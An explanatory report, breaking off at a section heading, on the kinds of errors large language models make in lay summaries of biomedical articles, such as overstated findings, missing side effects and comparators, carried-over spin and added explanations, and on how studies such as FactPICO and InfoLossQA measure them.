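# Errors in lay summaries of biomedical articles written by large language models: their types and how they are measured

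## What a lay summary is and what counts as an error in it

A lay summary, also called a plain language summary, is a short account of a research article for readers without medical training. Journals and research organisations publish lay summaries beside the technical abstract so that patients, journalists and scientists from other fields can learn what a study found without knowing the technical vocabulary. Traditionally, the study's authors or a professional editor wrote them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce fluent summaries in seconds. Some of these summaries misstate the finding, omit a side effect or explain the disease wrongly. Comparing a summary with its article catches only some of these errors, because a good lay summary also includes information that is not in the article.

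Publishers have different rules for lay summaries. PLOS Genetics' *Submission Guidelines* ask authors for a non-technical summary of 150 to 200 words, written in the first person for both scientists and non-scientists. At the journal eLife, an editor writes the summary, called a digest, from the authors' answers to four questions, and the authors check it. eLife's *Plain-language Summaries* suggests up to 150 words for the background a newcomer needs and 100 for the main findings. It also tells authors to name the species they studied and to avoid implying that a laboratory result will soon lead to a treatment.

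Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews (articles that gather and weigh all the studies on one medical question), has stricter rules. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) describes summaries for anyone who needs to make a healthcare decision, and suggests a reading age of about 11 for a British audience. The template includes a section with a heading such as "What is epilepsy?". Writers must report unwanted effects, or say that the studies did not report any, and must not recommend for or against a treatment.

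A lay summary therefore differs from a shortened abstract. In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected about 27,500 PLOS articles and 4,800 eLife articles with their lay summaries, and used a trained classifier to sort the sentences by function. Background made up 58% of the lay summary in PLOS and 55% in eLife, compared with 35% and 41% of the abstract. Results made up about a third of the abstract but only 18% of the lay summary. The extra background must come from the body of the article or the writer's own knowledge.

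### Asking a model for one

Researchers usually generate a lay summary by pasting the abstract into a prompt with a short instruction. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *FactPICO*, a set of 345 model-written lay summaries of 115 trial abstracts, using prompts meant to resemble what an ordinary person would type. For GPT-4, they wrote as a parent whose fifth grader wanted to know what the passage meant, pasted in the abstract, and asked for a summary that a fifth grader could understand. Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024), in *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, wrote "Summarize this article for non-experts" and pasted in the title, authors, abstract and first section.

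Neither prompt tells the model whether it may add anything. The model draws on both the pasted passage and its training data, and its output doesn't show which statements came from which. Whether a statement counts as an addition also depends on which passage was pasted. If the article's introduction explains what osteoarthritis is, the same explanation in the summary counts as an addition when the model was given only the abstract, but not when it was also given the introduction.

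Institutions already use such summaries. Yale School of Medicine's *AI-Generated Publication Summaries* describes summaries of about 400 words on the school's website. One of each paper's authors reviews the summary before publication. In September 2025, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* tested the two kinds against each other in a randomised trial with 465 adults.

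### The parts of a trial, and a result that stays open

Many of the summarised articles report randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or an alternative and compare how they fare. Medical researchers describe such a trial by four elements, abbreviated PICO: the population (who took part), the intervention (the treatment under test), the comparator (what the other group got) and the outcome (what the researchers measured). Joseph and colleagues distinguish the outcome from the result. For example, if a trial finds that a drug shortened headaches, the outcome is "duration of headache" and the result is that the drug reduced it. A summary can get one right and the other wrong.

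An invented trial makes this concrete. Its abstract reads:

> 120 adults with knee osteoarthritis took either drug A (an NSAID) or placebo for 12 weeks, with 60 in each group. Pain fell by 2.1 points out of 10 with drug A and by 1.6 points with placebo (difference 0.5, 95% interval -0.1 to 1.1). Nausea occurred in 7 people on drug A and 3 on placebo.

NSAIDs are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen. The population is adults with knee osteoarthritis, the intervention is drug A, the comparator is placebo, and the outcomes are pain and nausea.

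A lay reader is most likely to skip the interval. With only sixty people per group, chance alone will push the two averages apart a little. The 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the drug's true effect. Here it runs from -0.1 (drug A does slightly worse than placebo) to 1.1 (drug A takes off a full point more). Because the interval includes zero, which means no difference, the trial has not shown whether drug A beats placebo. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* calls it a common mistake to confuse a lack of evidence of an effect with evidence of no effect.

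Pitcher and colleagues keep intervals out of lay summaries and use wording to express uncertainty instead. A treatment "reduces" pain when the evidence is of high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, the writer says that the effect is unclear. They concede that readers interpret these words differently, and that French has at least three ways of translating "may". A model that simplifies the text can easily drop "probably" or "may", which makes the evidence sound more certain than it is.

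Now suppose that a model, given the invented abstract, returns this equally invented lay summary:

> (1) Osteoarthritis wears down the cushioning in the knee. (2) 120 people took drug A or a dummy pill for 12 weeks. (3) NSAIDs work by killing the nerves that carry pain. (4) Drug A eases knee pain. (5) If your knees hurt, ask your doctor for drug A.

It reads well, and most of it is defective:

- Sentence 1 is true, if simplified, but the abstract does not contain it.
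- Sentence 2 is correct.
- Sentence 3 is false. NSAIDs reduce the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that promote inflammation and pain, and they leave the nerves alive.
- Sentence 4 states as settled a benefit that the trial left open.
- Sentence 5 is advice, which the abstract does not give and its result would not justify.
- The nausea is missing.

### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source, meaning the text the model was given, supports it. It is factual if it is true according to medical knowledge, whether or not the source mentions it. A statement can therefore be both faithful and factual, only faithful, only factual, or neither.

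| | True | False, or not established |
|---|---|---|
| Source supports it | "120 people took drug A or a dummy pill for 12 weeks" | "Treatment A works at least as well as treatment B", taken from an abstract that oversells its own result |
| Source does not support it | "Osteoarthritis wears down the cushioning in the knee" | "NSAIDs work by killing the nerves that carry pain" |

The top right cell requires the source itself to be wrong, which is not rare. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies "spin", the practice of reporting a trial so that the treatment looks better than the data allow. It cites an earlier count that found spin in about 60% of a sample of abstracts whose main result was not statistically significant. One of its examples is a real trial in 400 women with advanced breast cancer, which measured how soon the disease progressed. The hazard ratio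 for treatment A against comparator B was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data fit anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. The abstract nonetheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective".

A lay summary that repeats this is faithful to the conclusion but tells the reader something unproven. It is arguably unfaithful to the results, because the abstract also gives the interval, but a checker that looks for a supporting sentence will find one. In the neutral version that researchers wrote for comparison, treatment A "was not more effective", which is still slightly too firm by Cochrane's standard.

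Yun and colleagues had 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, write lay summaries of 30 spun abstracts and of their neutral rewrites. Three of the models then read only the lay summaries and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun versions scored between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher on average, depending on which model did the rating. This is decent evidence that the spin carried over into the lay summaries, but it does not measure how far a human reader would be misled, because the raters were models.

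Sentence 4 of the invented summary is unfaithful because the source does not support "Drug A eases knee pain". This trial cannot establish whether the claim is factual, but it may well be, since other NSAIDs relieve the pain of osteoarthritis. One reason to judge faithfulness and factuality separately is that a summary can overstate its study and still be factual.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

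Researchers on automatic summarisation called unsupported statements hallucinations before anyone applied language models to medical abstracts at scale. Some authors use the word only for unsupported statements that are also false. This report uses it for any statement that the source does not support, even a true one.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided hallucinations by where their material comes from, using one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system called Khan a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan and the mayoralty are both in the article but the system combined them wrongly. Another system placed the election in 2016. This is an extrinsic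 hallucination, because the system added the year, which is correct but does not appear in the article.

Later papers often define the split more simply. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. If the document reports an earthquake in 2020, moving the earthquake to 2015 is intrinsic, and mentioning a flood that appears nowhere in the document is extrinsic. The two versions mostly agree, but they classify sentence 4 differently. By the 2020 definition it is intrinsic, because it misuses a result that the abstract contains. By the later one it is arguably extrinsic, because the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim that drug A does not work. The standard split therefore does not clearly classify overstatement of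 an uncertain finding, which is among the most consequential errors in a lay summary.

Additions cause more trouble. Joseph and colleagues note that in ordinary summarisation, researchers treat added content as extrinsic hallucination, and so as a fault. This was a sensible working rule for the systems of 2020, because Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But they also reported that there was no consensus on whether a summary may contain true additions, and argued that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are also factual. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allowed that true additions could improve a summary, and noted that hardly anyone was evaluating them.

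The rule fails completely for lay summaries, because they are meant to explain. One abstract in FactPICO concerned botulinum toxin for neck pain in "chronic whiplash syndrome". GPT-4 added in brackets that whiplash is an injury that happens if your head jerks hard. The abstract doesn't say this because its intended readers already know it. Removing the explanation would make the summary more faithful but less useful. Human writers also add explanations. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) looked at 200 human-written lay summaries, mostly from Cochrane, and their annotators classed 44% of the sentences as adding new content. You and Guo call such a sentence an "elaborative explanation", and one that rewords something in the abstract a "source simplification".

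The line between rewording and adding information is not sharp. In summarizing another FactPICO abstract, on the removal of third molars, Llama-2 wrote "wisdom teeth". The expert labelled this as added information that was correct. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases, so they presumably would not have counted it as a hallucination.

If some additions are welcome, checking a summary against its source is not enough to decide whether it is acceptable. Sentences 1 and 3 of the invented summary both add explanations that the abstract doesn't support, so a reader who has only the abstract can't tell them apart. Doing so requires a textbook or prior knowledge of how NSAIDs work.

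The textbook doesn't help with sentence 5 either, because advice is neither true nor false. In a real case from FactPICO, an abstract reported that morphine injected into arthritic knees worked as well as a steroid and was possibly the better option because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 suggested that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". The expert called this "definitely not factual or good advice to give", while granting that the information in it was technically true. Cochrane's ban on recommendations settles the case more simply, because it excludes such a sentence from a lay summary whatever the drug's merits.

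None of these terms covers the omission of nausea, because they all describe statements that the summary makes. If sentences 3, 4 and 5 were deleted, the rest would be true and harmless, but a reader would still not learn that 7 of the 60 people on drug A felt sick, compared with 3 of the 60 on placebo.

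## Distorted and missing findings

The invented summary of drug A distorted the pain benefit and omitted the nausea. A distorted finding is a result from the source that the summary reports with the wrong direction, strength, certainty or scope. An omission is missing information that would change what a reader concludes. The two often occur together, because the easiest way to overstate a result is to leave out its qualifications.

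### How a result changes in the rewriting

The pairs below show the main ways summaries get findings wrong. One pair comes from the invented trial. The others are real and come from FactPICO, by Joseph and colleagues, and from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which checked summaries for conclusions broader than those in the source.

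| What changes | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | Patients needed less painkiller after keyhole surgery (107 mg on average) than after open surgery (682 mg) | Keyhole surgery "needs more medicine to help with pain" (Llama-2) |
| A number | 80 patients, half on melatonin and half on placebo | "The medicine was given to 80 people" (Llama-2) |
| An aim becomes a result, and rats become people | The study asked "if raloxifene prevents" the damage that diabetes does to the bones of rats | Raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" (Llama-2) |
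| One trial becomes everyone | Over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease (Llama 3.3) |
| The past becomes a general truth | Drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
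| An association becomes a cause | Each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" (ChatGPT-4o) |
| An uncertain difference becomes an effect | Difference 0.5 points, 95% interval -0.1 to 1.1 | "Drug A eases knee pain" (invented) |
| The comparator disappears | Patients took either riociguat or placebo | "We compared the effects of riociguat", with no mention of placebo (Alpaca) |

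Readers can catch the errors in the top two rows by checking a number in the abstract. Most of the others are harder to see, because nearly every word in the summary has a counterpart in the abstract. Llama-2 turned a study of rats into a claim about a medicine for people just by leaving out the rats, and presented the study's aim as its finding by leaving out "if". The experts who labelled FactPICO classed Llama-2's sentence as added information, though "misreported results" would also fit.

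Besides the time limit, the dulaglutide sentence left out three details from the abstract, which were the doses, the comparison with placebo, and the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. A young person who hopes to lose weight on the drug would want to know that last point.

Lay summaries sometimes keep a word from the abstract that means something different to lay readers. In a journal, "significantly" usually means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large, but in everyday use it means "by a lot". A lay reader will therefore take the coffee sentence to mean that coffee makes little difference to the heartbeat, when the abstract reported only that the trial did not detect a difference. In the diabetes example, ChatGPT-4o introduced "significantly" where the abstract had said the risk was "incrementally" lower.

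Alpaca's sentence about riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, is true and follows the abstract almost word for word. But Alpaca left out the abstract's sentence naming the placebo, so the reader does not learn what the researchers compared the drug with.

### Which parts of a trial survive

FactPICO measures how often such errors affect each part of a trial. Joseph and colleagues drew their 115 abstracts at random from Evidence Inference 2.0, a collection of trial reports in which annotators had marked the passages that state results. They excluded any abstract with a human-written lay summary in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, because the models might have seen that summary in training. They then had three models available in 2023 rewrite every abstract, producing 345 summaries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, the smallest version of Meta's Llama-2, and Alpaca,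 a small model that Stanford researchers built on an earlier Llama.

Two medical students in their fifth year compared the summaries with the abstracts. They marked the population, intervention, comparator and outcome separately, on this scale:

- 4: the summary mentions the element and describes it accurately.
- 3: it mentions the element, but vaguely or somewhat inaccurately.
- 2: it describes the element with severe inaccuracies, or leaves out a critical descriptor.
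- 1: the element is missing.

A critical descriptor is a detail that readers need to understand the study. For example, one abstract concerned 84 patients with stones in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. GPT-4 described them as "two groups of people who all had this treatment". The evaluator marked the population as mentioned but missing critical information, because readers never learn what was wrong with these people. In another trial, doctors gave psychotic patients either 20 mg or 5 mg of haloperidol a day. GPT-4 described the doses as "bigger or smaller amounts", which counted as vague.

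Most trials report several results, and a summary can get some right and others wrong. The students therefore marked each result on its own: 4 for accurate, 3 for vague or slightly inaccurate, 2 for inaccurate and 1 for not mentioned. They also labelled any information that the model had added. The average marks were:

| Model | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Results | Average |
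|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.30 | 3.70 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2 | 2.71 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

Summaries from all three models usually stated which treatment the researchers tested (the intervention) and what they measured (the outcome). They were less reliable about who took part, what the treatment was compared with and what the trial found.

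The averages are hard to interpret beyond that, because the scale combines distortion with omission and scores omission lower. A summary that gets the comparator badly wrong scores 2 and one that never mentions it scores 1, although the wrong statement could easily be more harmful to a patient. GPT-4's average of 3.25 for results could come from many slightly vague statements or from a few missing ones among accurate ones.

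In a separate count, the two students found at least one outright contradiction of the abstract in about 25% of Llama-2's summaries, 10% of GPT-4's and 9% of Alpaca's, although they agreed poorly on what qualified as a contradiction.

#### A result without its comparator

Omitting a comparator can do much more harm than leaving out a detail, as happened in one of GPT-4's summaries. The abstract described a trial in which some participants got general healthy eating advice and others got personalised advice at various levels. One level included a test for a gene that matters for heart health and advice on getting enough of the vitamin folate.

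GPT-4's summary did not mention general or personalised advice. It stated that scientists wanted to know whether people who know they carry a risky gene eat more healthily, and that participants learned whether they had the gene. It then reported no difference in folate intake between people with and without the gene, and concluded that "knowing if they have the risk gene didn't make people eat healthier".

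That conclusion doesn't follow from the study as the summary describes it. To find out whether knowing about the gene changes what people eat, researchers must compare people who know with people who don't. In the summary, everyone knows, and the comparison is between carriers and non-carriers. If the news had prompted both groups to eat much more folate, they would still not differ, and the summary would report that knowing made no difference. GPT-4 left out the group needed for the right comparison, which got general advice. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the omissions make it impossible to understand the actual result. Readers have no way of noticing the problem, because the summary is fluent and ends with a clear answer.

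#### Why the copying model came out as most accurate

Alpaca was a much weaker model than GPT-4, yet it scored higher in every column, largely by copying from the abstracts. Joseph and colleagues measured the overlap between each summary and its abstract with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Alpaca's summaries averaged 0.48, GPT-4's 0.15 and Llama-2's 0.14. A copied sentence keeps its hedges, numbers and past tense, so evaluators find little to mark down.

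GPT-4 and Llama-2 made the abstracts almost three grades easier on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. Alpaca made them slightly harder.

Joseph and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which is plausible because every rephrasing can introduce an error. But the prompts for GPT-4 and Llama-2 asked for language that a fifth grader could understand, while Alpaca's asked for a version that would be easier for non-native speakers of English. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from their instructions. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified to about the same degree, yet GPT-4 was clearly more accurate, so a simple summary need not be as inaccurate as Llama-2's were.

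### Conclusions that grow

Peters and Chin-Yee examined whether summaries state broader conclusions than the texts they summarize. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They took half of their 200 abstracts from four general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The prompts asked for a summary, not a lay summary, so this error might be more or less common in lay summaries.

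Two coders read each text, original or summary, and classed its conclusions as generalised if they contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which is an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense;
- a recommendation to do something.

They classed everything else as restricted. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the other two. The older models most often changed a claim about the people studied into a generic one. GPT-4 Turbo made that change in about a quarter of its summaries, and turned a description into a recommendation in only 2.5%.

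The results for the medical abstracts are the most relevant here. The researchers gave some of the models a second prompt, which told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. The percentages are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion:

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
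| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Across the ten models and all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in an abstract. For Llama 3.3 alone, Peters and Chin-Yee describe summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 20 abstracts in 100 generalise and 89 summaries in 100 do, the odds are 20 to 80 for abstracts and 89 to 11 for summaries. The second is about 32 times as high as the first, and the study's statistical adjustments bring the figure to 39. In plain counts, about four and a half times as many summaries as abstracts generalised, which is still a very large increase.

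They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. Llama's results fit that conclusion, but those of OpenAI's models fit it only up to ChatGPT-4o, since ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The rate for Claude rose from 19% to 40% between versions 2 and 3.7, although the difference from the original abstracts was not statistically significant for any of the three Claude models.

#### What counts as an overgeneralisation

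The coding records the form of a sentence and not whether it is true, so a summary in the present tense may well be factual. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence warranted a generalisation, and they accept that generalising is a normal part of science. They judged summaries against the original text, so in the terms used here they measured faithfulness.

Cochrane's recommended wordings, such as "probably reduces", are in the present tense, so the coding scheme would class a summary that follows Cochrane's guidance as generalised. The present tense suits Cochrane reviews, which combine many studies to say what a treatment does in general, but it is harder to justify in a summary of a single trial. Even in single-trial summaries, some of the flagged changes are slight. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients.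 Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered", and the coders counted this as a new recommendation. The percentages are best read as the share of summaries that use broad language, from the dulaglutide sentence to much milder cases.

#### The comparison with human summaries

To check whether human summarisers also generalise findings, Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full articles on clinical studies for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published an expert's summary. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more often than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4 (the web version of the same model), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

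The comparison with *Journal Watch* shows that a summary can be short without broadening the conclusion. It doesn't show that models do worse than human writers of lay summaries, because *Journal Watch* is written by experts for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office, which has reasons to promote its research, might generalise more. The comparison included no Claude models.

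#### Why asking for accuracy backfired

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, whose rate of such conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model tested with both prompts that did not show an increase.

The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the DeepSeek figures suggest. The overall odds ratio of 1.90 has a 95% interval of 1.11 to 3.26, and its p-value of 0.020 only just met the study's threshold of 0.025. The study also tested only one wording of the request for accuracy. Its other alternative prompt, which asked the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, had no significant effect overall, but DeepSeek rose to 68% and Llama 3.3 fell from 89% to 76%. Small changes in a prompt evidently affect the models' output, so a differently worded request for accuracy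 might work better.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then think of little else, but they say that this remains to be tested. Another possible explanation is that the prompt makes a model more likely to add a broad closing sentence, which would raise the rate because one broad sentence is enough to class a whole summary as generalised. Several of their examples are closing sentences that begin with words like "Overall, the study suggests" or "The key takeaway is".

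Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a stronger effect than the wording. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Users of ordinary chatbot websites usually can't change this setting.

#### Why models generalise, and whether newer ones still do

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the cause is how models are trained. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It suggests another possible cause, which is that models may overuse generics because they rate them as too credible. But it also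 notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge and related findings. A generic in a summary may therefore sometimes reflect other research, which would make it factual but not necessarily faithful to the article being summarized.

Later models still fall short of human summarisers, at least on texts outside medicine. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries by humans, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models without knowing which was which. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. The datasets included science news but were not specifically biomedical, and Liu and colleagues did not count overgeneralisations, so their results don't show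 whether models have become less prone to overgeneralise since March 2025.

A model asked to check for overstated claims can miss them. In tests on policy briefs about scientific papers, *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often labelled such claims as fully supported by the paper.

### When the source has already overstated the result

The errors described so far are departures from the abstract, but a summary that is faithful to its abstract can still mislead if the abstract contains spin. Yun and colleagues tested this with 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, each with a spun and a neutral version. Models rated the treatment as more beneficial when given lay summaries of the spun versions than when given those of the neutral versions.

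Two summaries by OpenBioLLM 70B, a model adapted for medicine, show how this happens. One is of a spun abstract and the other of a neutral abstract for the same trial, which compared a treatment for brain tumours with observation alone. Both summaries report that patients did not live longer or stay independent for longer, but that the treatment held back the cancer in the brain. The summary of the spun abstract concludes that the treatment "did help lower the risk of the tumors returning", while the summary of the neutral abstract mentions side effects and concludes that, for most outcomes, the treatment was no better than observation. Checking the more favourable summary against the spun abstract might well reveal no errors.

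Another pair of abstracts concerned a leukaemia treatment. Given the neutral abstract, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine". Given the spun one, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, that girls did better on the treatment than boys, and that using the treatment "was a good thing for survival". Emphasising a subgroup is a classic form of spin, and here it made the lay summary contradict itself.

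#### How much of the spin gets through

The three models that rated the lay summaries for likely benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, had also rated the abstracts. Comparing the two sets of ratings gives an idea of how much spin the rewriting removed. The figures are the average difference between the spun and neutral versions:

| Rater | Abstracts | Lay summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
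| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The rewriting removed almost none of the spin. These averages don't show the models adding any either, although Yun and colleagues say it is still unclear whether models amplify it.

In an earlier experiment, clinicians and cancer researchers rated the same 30 pairs of abstracts, and their ratings of the versions with and without spin differed by only 0.71 points. The models' ratings differed far more, so they probably overstate the effect of spin on expert readers. Lay readers might be easier to sway, but Yun and colleagues did not test any.

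Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with GPT-4o writing the neutral versions. The lay summaries again differed in the expected direction, but the gap was smaller, at 0.80 to 1.70 points depending on the rater. They think it shrank because a model wrote the neutral versions. If GPT-4o left some of the spin in, the two versions of each abstract would have been more alike.

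#### What could reduce it

Many models can recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the 60 cancer abstracts as spun or neutral, although the average for all 22 models was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet even the better detectors rated spun abstracts much more favourably than neutral ones. Yun and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. Averaged over all the models, this cut the difference in ratings between spun and neutral cancer abstracts from 3.38 points to 1.14. They did not test whether the same instruction would make lay summaries more sober.

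A model that sees only the abstract can't report findings the abstract leaves out, whatever the prompt. For the breast cancer trial whose spun abstract called treatment A "at least as effective", only the neutral version reports that 35.4% of patients in the treatment A group and 33.5% in the comparator group had died.

Giving the model the full article would help with that, and might also improve the tone. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. As in the study of spin, the rater was a model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. In most fields other than the humanities and social sciences, articles tended to word the result more cautiously in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. Access to the full article would therefore do little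 for the tone if the model relied mainly on the conclusion.

### What is missing

Most omissions in lay summaries are of information that the abstract contains. *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) recorded such omissions after a 2023 version of GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of randomised trials. Three linguistics students with experience of medical texts looked for lost information, with two of them working separately on each abstract. They imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, and wrote each loss as a question that this patient might ask after reading the summary, with an answer from the abstract. This produced 1,000 question-answer pairs.

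One abstract reported that exercising by turning a crank with the arms benefited the lining of the arm's main artery more when people also received electrical stimulation of the legs. GPT-4 wrote that the combination "can improve arm function", which a reader would probably take to mean stronger or more flexible arms. The annotator asked how the researchers measured how well the stimulation works, and the answer was that they measured how far the artery widens. The summary also left out that the benefit appeared both after a single session and after repeated ones, which led to a second question about the timeframes over which the stimulation helps.

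Trienes and colleagues call the loss of the timeframes a deletion, because the summary omits them entirely. They call "arm function" an oversimplification, because it keeps some of the original information but is too vague to convey the original meaning. This example could equally count as a distorted finding. Oversimplifications made up 74% of the losses and deletions 26%.

Lack of space does not explain much of this, because GPT-4's simplified versions were almost as long as the abstracts, averaging 271 tokens (words and punctuation marks) compared with 312. GPT-4 used the space for plainer and less specific wording.

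#### What gets lost

About 42% of the questions concerned the methods section of the abstract, and only 3.5% the conclusion. The most common type, about a third, was about how the researchers had done something, such as how they had measured patients' need for painkillers. A quarter were about what exactly a term referred to, such as which kind of hip operation the patients had. Another 17% were about quantities, and 8% were about a comparison between groups. Questions about consequences, which include experimental results, were rarer. They made up 13.5% of deletions but only 3% of oversimplifications, so GPT-4 tended to omit results entirely rather than oversimplify them.

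A lay summary is supposed to leave things out, so the 1,000 pairs can't be counted as 1,000 errors. Many patients, for example, can do without the timeframes of the leg stimulation. An omission in the stricter sense must change what the reader concludes, and Trienes and colleagues did not ask their annotators to judge that. The annotators also often disagreed about what a patient would want to know. Two people reading the same abstract agreed moderately well on which sentences had lost something, but seldom marked exactly the same words.

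#### Why checking each sentence cannot find an omission

The usual way to check a summary is to ask whether the source supports each sentence. This method misses omissions because it checks only what the summary includes. If the invented summary of drug A were cut to "120 people took drug A or a dummy pill for 12 weeks", it would get a perfect score because the abstract supports that sentence, even though it reports no result or side effect. Deleting text can therefore raise this kind of score while making the summary less informative.

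To find what is missing, the check has to run in the opposite direction. One of the automatic methods that Trienes and colleagues tested does this in three steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the source into single facts. For drug A, these would include "7 people on drug A had nausea" and "3 people on placebo had nausea".
2. A second program takes each fact and decides whether the summary implies it, contradicts it or does neither.
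3. If the summary does neither, the fact has been lost, and a language model writes a question and answer about it.

This would catch the nausea, but it would also flag the 95% interval and the number of people in each group, which a good lay summary may leave out on purpose. The method produced 16.5 questions per abstract, compared with 9.6 from the two human annotators together. It at least partly recovered 43% of the human questions, and the summary already answered about a quarter of the questions it produced. GPT-4, given the annotators' instructions and one example, produced a smaller share of already answered questions (8.5%) but recovered only about 32% of the human ones. Both methods could find missing facts, but neither was good at selecting the ones a patient would want to know.

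A checklist avoids part of this difficulty by specifying in advance what a summary must contain. Cochrane's template does this for unwanted effects, and FactPICO's four elements similarly let evaluators mark a comparator as missing. But FactPICO treats side effects as one outcome among others, and evaluators could disregard a missing outcome if they thought it unimportant. In one case, Llama-2's summary of a malaria trial said that one drug was better than another at keeping the disease from coming back, and an evaluator marked it down for omitting side effects, time to recovery and survival.

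## Explanations that the article does not contain

One way to prevent omissions is to tell the model to explain difficult details instead of deleting them. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tried this on extracts from ten research papers widely discussed on Reddit, on subjects from public policy to nanotechnology. In one experiment, they allowed OpenAI's GPT-3 to omit details. Its simplest versions averaged 259 words and kept 42% of the information. In a later experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one sentence at a time and told it to explain every detail. Its simplest versions kept 98% of the information but averaged about 1,000 words, twice the length of the extracts.

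Most of those extra words were explanation, and much of it was not in the extracts. Added explanations are definitions, background facts, examples and advice that the source does not contain. They can help a reader who would otherwise be lost, but they can also contain errors that checking against the source won't reveal.

### Why models add content

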